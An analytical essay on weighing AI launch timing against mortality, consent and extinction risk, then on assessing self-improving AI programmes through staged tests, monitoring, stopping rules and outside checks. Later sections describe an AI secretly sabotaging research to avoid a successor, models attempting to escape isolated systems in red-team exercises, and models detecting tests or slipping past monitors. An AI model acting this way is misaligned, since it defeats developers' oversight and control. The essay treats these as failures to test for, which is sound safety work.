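People often care less about benefits the further off they are. Bostrom models this with a yearly discount of 3%, which shrinks the value of distant centuries and so weakens the case for hurrying. That case grows stronger again if life is better after the launch. The table assumes that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds in all but the fourth row are illustrative calculations from his formulas.

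| What counts | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 15% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | 25% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 21% | 8.4 years |
| Discounted, with life ten times as good and no fall in the value of extra years | 32% | 4.1 years |

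The threshold in this example can't rise above 34% (illustration), however good life after the launch might be. Once the benefit is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change the best strategy, which is to balance the risk of a failed launch against the risk of dying before it happens.

A higher discount rate can also lengthen or shorten the wait. It always lengthens the wait when life after the launch is no better than before. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising the rate from 3% to 5% shortens the wait in this example from 6.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

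### What are extra centuries worth?

In the simple models, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years, but few people think this way. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore adds a utility function in which the value of a life grows as its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics.

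That correction may be far too small. Someone with this utility function would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life. Since 1,400 years is about five doublings of 40, we can calculate the break-even risk from the risk people would accept for one doubling. The 40% figure and the table are illustrations, and the table covers only the choice between launching now and never.

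| Highest risk of death accepted to double one's remaining life | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Anyone who would refuse a 1% chance of dying today in exchange for another 40 years should refuse a launch with a risk above 5%, even if they accept the rest of the model. The 0.74 comes from studies about lives much shorter than 1,400 years, so the whole calculation depends on extrapolating far beyond their evidence.

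### Wealth and the value of safety

The economist Charles Jones studied the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with economic growth as the main benefit. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to run it for depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

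Suppose, as a simple example, that running the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the planner stops the AI, people keep the wealth they have gained and the risk ends. Another year of running it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. This ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar is worth less to them while staying alive is worth as much as before.

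| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Time to run the AI | Total extinction risk | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.3 times |

Under logarithmic utility, the common assumption shown in the first row, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With the utility function in the second row, the planner accepts only a 4% chance, even though the facts about AI are the same. Economists whose models support a large gamble should therefore state the utility function next to the result.

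Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well. Under the second row's assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 14%, because money can add only a limited amount to the value of a year of life. Doubling everyone's remaining life, with no extra wealth, would justify a risk of 50%. Both figures are illustrations, but they suggest that most of the case for accepting a large risk comes from longer life rather than faster growth.

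The same reasoning supports spending on safety. In a 2007 paper, Robert Hall and Jones explained that societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer because each further purchase matters less, while another year of life is worth as much as before. Jones extended this reasoning in *Life and Growth* (2016), in which the best choice can be to restrain growth or to redirect innovation towards saving lives. Under the second row's assumption, for example, a society that doubled its consumption would value a year of life at 13 times that year's consumption, up from six times.

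We can turn this into a rough budget for AI safety. If people have 40 years left and value each at six times their yearly consumption, removing 0.1 percentage points of immediate extinction risk is worth 24% of a year's consumption to them. As an illustration, a programme that removed a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would be worth about 9%, or nearly 1% of each year's consumption for a decade. The true figure is somewhat lower, because many people now alive will have died of other causes before part of that risk arises. The estimate gives no weight to future generations, so even someone who cares only about present people has a strong reason to pay for safety.

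### What the impersonal view counts

In the impersonal account, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay in technology can therefore, in theory, be best if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that value, and one percentage point of existential risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, so avoiding that risk would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

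In practice, nobody could safely wait that long. For illustration, at a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of delay is therefore the chance that another disaster strikes first, which the survival model measures. In that model, with the same hazard and AI risk falling by 10% a year, the chance of survival is highest if we wait until AI risk is about 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

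People who hold the two views can therefore agree on every fact and still differ by a factor of about 19 on how much risk is acceptable. The next table illustrates this, assuming an AI risk of 10% today.

| | Launch now | Wait 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk at the launch | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a person alive today survives until the launch and through it | 90% | 56% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 97% |

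Waiting 23 years would be a disaster for people alive today, because in the model 44% of them die of ordinary causes before the wait ends. From the impersonal view, most of those deaths would not affect humanity's prospects, since new people are born in the meantime. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 9 years under the person-affecting view and 39 years under the survival model.

On the impersonal view, which counts future people equally, waiting can be better even if humanity's future is not very long. In this example, waiting reduces the average living person's life expectancy by about 460 years and raises humanity's chance of survival by nearly seven percentage points. With 8 billion people alive at any time, waiting is better on this view if a surviving humanity would last more than about 7,000 years (illustration). People who reject this conclusion usually deny that a person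 who never exists has lost anything. More evidence about AI could not settle that disagreement, so an assessor should present both results and state the view each depends on.

### Who gains and who is exposed

Average life expectancy also hides conflicts among people alive now. Two hypothetical people who would face the same danger from a launch illustrate this. Under the timing formula, an old person with a 10% yearly chance of dying should accept a launch once the AI risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old who already has the death rate that AI is supposed to provide loses no life expectancy by waiting another year, so has no reason to accept any risk yet.

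Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, as they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that the best launch date is also earlier under the many ethical theories that give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. That depends on whether the worst off are people with few years left, which gives priority to the old, or people who have had few years so far, which gives priority to the young.

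He doubts the second measure, citing the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a drug, when there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the younger one should have the stronger claim. He also rejects a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little, though he accepts that it would make the best wait considerably longer. He thinks people find the view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

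That study is good evidence that old people want to live. But the argument for an early launch depends on their being willing to risk the time they have, and the study is poor evidence of that, because patients who would give up at most a month for excellent health seem very reluctant to take such a risk.

The benefits may also reach people unequally, a question that Bostrom mostly leaves aside. Suppose one person in ten gets 1,400 years and everyone else gets the usual 40. Average life expectancy rises to 176 years, and the break-even risk calculated from that average is still 77%. But nine tenths of humanity would face that risk for no gain in lifespan. Giving priority to the worst off would then count against the launch, since the poor are the most likely to be left out.

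### Consent

Launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who have refused it, whereas a heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population first.

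Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments on his paper. He wrote that analysing the trade-offs of an operation can help a patient choose, but doesn't settle who ought to make the choice. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, and it also means that the result doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it.

If a majority of, for illustration, 60% consented to a launch, about 3.2 billion people would still face a risk of death that they had rejected. A ban also exposes people to harm without their consent, since some who would have chosen the gamble will die of diseases that AI might have cured. But the two cases aren't equal, because a launch adds a new risk and a ban leaves people with the risks they already have. Kent's objection to the dominant-risk argument also applies here: a developer isn't entitled to put people in danger now just because everyone dies eventually.

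### Would only AI extend life so far?

The high thresholds depend on AI extending life enormously and nothing else doing so in the meantime. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, waiting would do much less harm, and the timing threshold would fall from 19% to about 4% in an illustrative calculation. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which deaths before launch are already as low as he expects superintelligence to make them. This lengthens the best wait from 6 to 18 years, or to 34 years at half the discount rate, in a scenario where AGI is available immediately and starts with an 80% risk.

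He says that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best date back considerably, but he gives no probability that anyone will develop them without superintelligence. That probability deserves as much attention as the rate of safety progress, for which he runs eight scenarios. Even a treatment that is years away would matter, because people who expect to live long enough to receive it have less to lose by waiting. Faster medical research would therefore save lives directly and also lower the AI risk that people alive today have reason to accept.

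The models also treat death as the worst possible result. But a technology that could keep people healthy for centuries could also prolong their lives under a permanent tyranny, so the probability of everyone dying is not enough to decide whether to launch. As an illustration, if those centuries would be as bad as ordinary life is good, launching is worthwhile only when the good outcome is at least three percentage points more likely than the terrible one.

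### The wish for humanity to continue

Besides long lives for themselves, people alive today want good lives for their children, and many want the world to go on after them. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Haggstrom objects that this covers only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations.

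Governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, as defenders of the narrower calculation can point out, but people can care less about the future without being indifferent to extinction. Even a modest concern for humanity's future has a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances. They would wait about 20 years instead of 9, and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. A person-affecting view that respects what living people want can therefore come much closer to the impersonal answer than one that counts only their years of life.

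Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would take anything like the gambles in the tables. He expects most would flatly reject a 1,000-year life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He has no survey to support this, and people often give confused answers about small risks and unfamiliar benefits. But the health-economics estimate doesn't account for the wish for humanity to continue, so it can't prove him wrong. Researchers could ask a large sample which risks they would accept for themselves alone and which for everyone at once. If people accepted much less risk for everyone, the difference would show how much the models leave out.

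### From "raises life expectancy" to "acceptable"

Whether a launch raises average life expectancy is a separate question from whether anyone may take the risk. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his go/no-go model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost nobody would call the second acceptable, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one to rebuild.

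A reader who commented on the Bostrom paper asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. For example, if each of ten generations had accepted a 19% risk of extinction for its own benefit, humanity would have had a 12% chance of reaching the eleventh. If the technology does what its supporters hope, a successful launch would end ageing and so remove the reason for any later gamble. Otherwise, the next generation will face the same argument.

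Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in the comments he adds that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision. Yet in his abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", without saying in that sentence that the claim depends on a particular ethical view. Haggstrom dreads policymakers taking the paper literally as a guide to policy.

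An assessor can guard against this by stating the result in full, as in "Launching at a 19% risk maximizes the expected years of life of people now alive, if safe AI gives them 1,400 years each." Readers can check that claim. Shortening it to "A 19% risk is acceptable" leaves out the assumption about lifespan and the people who would be exposed to the risk without agreeing to it.

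## Structuring an assessment of self-improving AI

Most people who have to decide about AI are judging one programme, not superintelligence in general. Suppose a company wants AI agents to do most of the research on its next model, and a board or a regulator has to approve the plan. The assessment can follow this order:

1. List the alternatives.
2. Name the uncertain facts that would change the choice.
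3. Score the risk added, the risk removed and the other benefits separately, over the same period.
4. Say who bears each of them.
5. Set limits and stopping rules before the work starts.
6. Have outsiders check the facts and the rules.

The company can proceed, proceed in stages with a test before each, pause, or join an agreement not to build the system. Comparing only "proceed" with "never build" repeats the mistake in Baum's downside dilemma, which left out delay.

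The assessment should also define "pause". In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord said he preferred a moratorium to a pause. He argued that work resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. The assessment should therefore state who may restart the work and on what evidence.

### What self-improvement changes

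A self-improving system keeps changing after it is assessed, whereas an inspector can usually assume that a bridge or a drug will stay the same. The system's abilities may grow faster than the safety work meant to control them, and tests written for weaker versions go out of date. But such systems can also do safety research, which could help oversight keep up.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

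AI may not speed up safety research as much as other AI research. It probably helps most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently. Much safety research is hard to check, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in other situations. Ord adds that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding she would have gained from doing it, so the people supervising the work may learn less as it speeds up.

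A little evidence points the other way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. These figures cover only one week, and computing power is a poor measure of safety research, much of which depends more on time than on chips.

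### Does the feedback sustain itself?

The idea of self-improving AI goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

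Good's conclusion needs another premise. A better machine can design a better successor, but each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when the feedback would be strong enough to overcome this. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. It happens when

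(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1, meaning each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of research effort. The third factor, how much capability rises with efficiency, is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The process sustains itself if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

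The best available figure is lower, at a 9% productivity gain per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. The 9% figure assumes that the models provided no uplift at the start of that period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

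This calculation is very rough, and different inputs could raise or lower the result. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point (illustration). But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold (illustration).

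The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. For example, with the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list reasons it might stall, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double.

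Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to find, or from rare new ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. He also compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate. It might need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job, because some experience can only be gained over time.

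That lag is little reassurance about control, because a system could be excellent at software and AI research, where most of the supervision has to happen, long before it could run a large company. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked skills than in all skills.

The most important uncertainty for the decision is whether oversight keeps up with AI research. An assessor doesn't need to settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because even a burst that triples the speed of research for a year and then dies out could leave the safety staff behind.

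### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI would have the same reason as people to fear a smarter successor, which might have different goals and push the original aside. The AI could not easily prevent this by copying its goals into the successor, because the goals it learned may differ from those its makers wrote down, and nobody can read learned goals out of a neural network.

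The outcome then depends on which of three abilities AI systems gain first: recognizing this danger, improving AI, or aligning the improved version. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. Nearly everyone can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, few people can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, if the AI systems can influence it.

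So far, AI systems seem to have little say in whether they are improved, since developers direct the agents that do the work. Salib concedes that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves. He also assumes that an AI has lasting goals of its own to protect, which is the same doubtful step as in Carlsmith's third premise.

Salib suggests that an AI that did resist might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware. A developer whose model secretly sabotages its work has already lost control of the model, even if, in Salib's view, the sabotage might save people from building something worse. An assessor should give the argument little weight as a reason for lower risk, and add sabotage of research to the list of failures to test for.

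### A staged decision, step by step

The following example is an illustration with invented probabilities. Oversight keeps up with a programme with probability 70%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is then 1%. With probability 30% oversight falls behind, and the chance is 20%. If the company simply proceeds, the risk is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

Falling behind accounts for 6 of the 6.7 points, so a test for it is worth a lot. Suppose the company first runs a limited stage, in which a test detects that oversight is falling behind 80% of the time. It then waits until the total risk is down to 5.5%, for instance a 5% risk from AI and 0.5% from other dangers during a five-year delay. The risk of the staged plan is

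0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × (0.8 × 5.5% + 0.2 × 20%) = 3.2%

If the test catches only 40% of the bad cases, the result is about 5%. The table adds the other alternatives and uses a round 0.1% a year for all background risk. It assumes that a pause leaves the AI risk at 1% if oversight would have kept up anyway.

| Alternative | Existential risk | Delay to the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 6.7% | None |
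| Stages, test catches 80% | 3.2% | Five years, with probability 24% |
| Stages, test catches 40% | 5.0% | Five years, with probability 12% |
| Pause for five years first | 2.7% | Five years |
| Agree not to build | 0.1% a year, if the agreement holds | Permanent |

Pausing first is safer than the staged plan unless the test catches more than about 92% of the bad cases, but the staged plan usually brings the benefits sooner. An agreement that held would remain less risky than the better staged plan for about 33 years, and less risky than proceeding for about 69 years, even if a successful AI would have ended all other dangers.

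These figures ignore false alarms. If the test also stopped the programme in a fifth of the cases where oversight was keeping up, the extra wait would add only 0.07 percentage points of existential risk. The wait would also postpone the benefits by five years, which matters far more to someone who holds the person-affecting view.

The test reduces risk only if people act on it. If it catches 80% of the bad cases but managers stop the work in only half of those, it is no better than a test that catches 40% and is always acted on. An assessor should therefore examine both the test and the company's record of stopping work when a test finds a problem.

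Evaluators can estimate what share of failures a test catches by planting some and counting how many it finds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its isolated research systems. But planted failures resemble ones people have already thought of, so the estimate probably overstates how well the test would catch new ones like those OpenAI's staff encountered in July.

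### Three scores, and who bears them

The example gives only the risk added and, for the agreement, a crude allowance for the risk removed. A full assessment lists the risk added, the risk removed and the benefits separately. If it combines them from the start, a reader can't tell whether a good total comes from a safe programme or from an optimistic guess about cures for ageing.

The three scores must also use the same baseline. A company may argue that its programme adds little risk because a rival would build the same system a year later. But the rival's system would also produce the same cures a year later, so the company can claim only the benefit of having them a year sooner. Counting all the benefits but only the extra risk would make almost any programme look good.

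The entries affect different people. Everyone shares the danger, but the company's owners and customers gain first. Employees are unusual because they share the profits and the danger and know the most about both. Recording who each entry affects makes it harder to pass off a benefit to shareholders as a benefit to humanity.

### What developers measure

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic released three sets of measurements in September 2026. One is an automation index, built from the company's internal records, that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached AL5.

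The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Anthropic has also set a threshold based on speed, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research. Suppose AI did 26% of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before. Research would go only 35% faster, and AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed. The real effect is harder to calculate, because AI also helps people with most of the other tasks.

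A doubling of research speed also differs from the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Research could double in speed once and then stay at that pace, or it could start to accelerate itself well before its speed had doubled. Because the doubling has to be sustained, months may pass before anyone can confirm it. A doubling is a reasonable threshold for stronger safeguards, but it comes late for deciding whether to continue. Tracking how much each new model adds to research effort would give an earlier warning.

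The figures on monitoring are more useful for judging whether oversight keeps up. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to a person. The company therefore relies almost entirely on AI to monitor its agents. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a great deal. The only way to tell is to plant failures deliberately and see whether the monitor catches them.

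### Stopping rules and safety cases

A stopping rule should specify the observation that triggers it, the person who has to act and what has to happen before work resumes. Useful triggers for self-improving AI include planted failures that the monitors miss, an unexpected jump in research speed, and AI reasoning that people can no longer read. Ord considers readable reasoning an extraordinary safety advantage, and thinks research that gives it up for more capability could be among the most harmful ever done.

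Developers already have partial versions of such rules. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller ones to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, which is close to the staged plan in the example. The company's older rules, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), are more general. They list self-improvement among the abilities OpenAI tracks and set two levels, High and Critical. Before release, models at the High level need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed those levels.

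OpenAI has a separate condition for the last step, fully autonomous self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company says nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, and that the choice must depend on human control and on informed democratic decisions about benefits and risks. But full autonomy may develop gradually. If people nominally supervise every task but understand less of the work each month, oversight can fail before the condition applies.

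In September OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training new models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that OpenAI's version would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of present practice if fully carried out.

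A safety case written before training has to rely on evidence from earlier models and on the strength of the containment, because the system itself cannot yet be tested. For self-improving AI, that evidence quickly becomes outdated, so the developer should state the level of ability above which the case no longer applies. Otherwise, a developer can reuse an argument about an earlier model for one that is far more capable.

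The main change since October is that OpenAI has begun to put this into practice. Its November post says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Because of the summer's incidents, it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The internal stages matter most, because a model can help build its successor without being released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. A regulator who looks only at public releases could miss most of a self-improvement programme.

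### Numerical limits

Some proposals would add a numerical limit on risk, as in nuclear power and aviation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be no more likely than about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

Copying such a number for AI would be a mistake. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, would meet the reactor limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, even though core damage may kill nobody. If core damage hypothetically killed 1,000 people on average, that limit would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year for each reactor. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the same allowance is a yearly risk of 1 in 80 billion.

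Nobody could show that an AI programme meets a limit like that. Engineers can test valves and engines thousands of times and combine the failure rates. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, all resembling the real danger. No test safely reproduces an AI takeover, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested.

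A limit can still be useful if everyone understands that it applies to a credence. It forces the people in charge to write down and defend their estimate, and lets others see when the estimate changes. In the example, a limit of 4% would rule out proceeding at once and allow the staged plan only with the better test. Developers can also set firm numerical limits on things they can measure, such as the share of planted failures that a monitor misses.

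### Checks from outside

Developers choose the tests, run them and profit when their models pass, so someone else has to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Anthropic has since gone further, with plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

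Access like that would let outsiders find out whether managers act on an alarm, which no published index shows. The outsiders' independence will depend on who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they are allowed to publish findings it dislikes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to gain by testing less, but a body run by three developers would need outside members to count as an outside check.

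Evaluators also need a wider brief than the developers' documents give them. The thresholds, reviews and measurements concern the danger that AI adds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions both enormous possible benefits for science and healthcare and the risk that people lose control, but does not weigh them against each other. The safety reviews are not designed to estimate how much risk from war or disease a successful system would remove, or who would gain. A developer can therefore pass every review without showing that its programme is worth the risk. It should have to make that case in writing, with estimates for all three scores, so that evaluators can test the claimed benefits as strictly as the safeguards.
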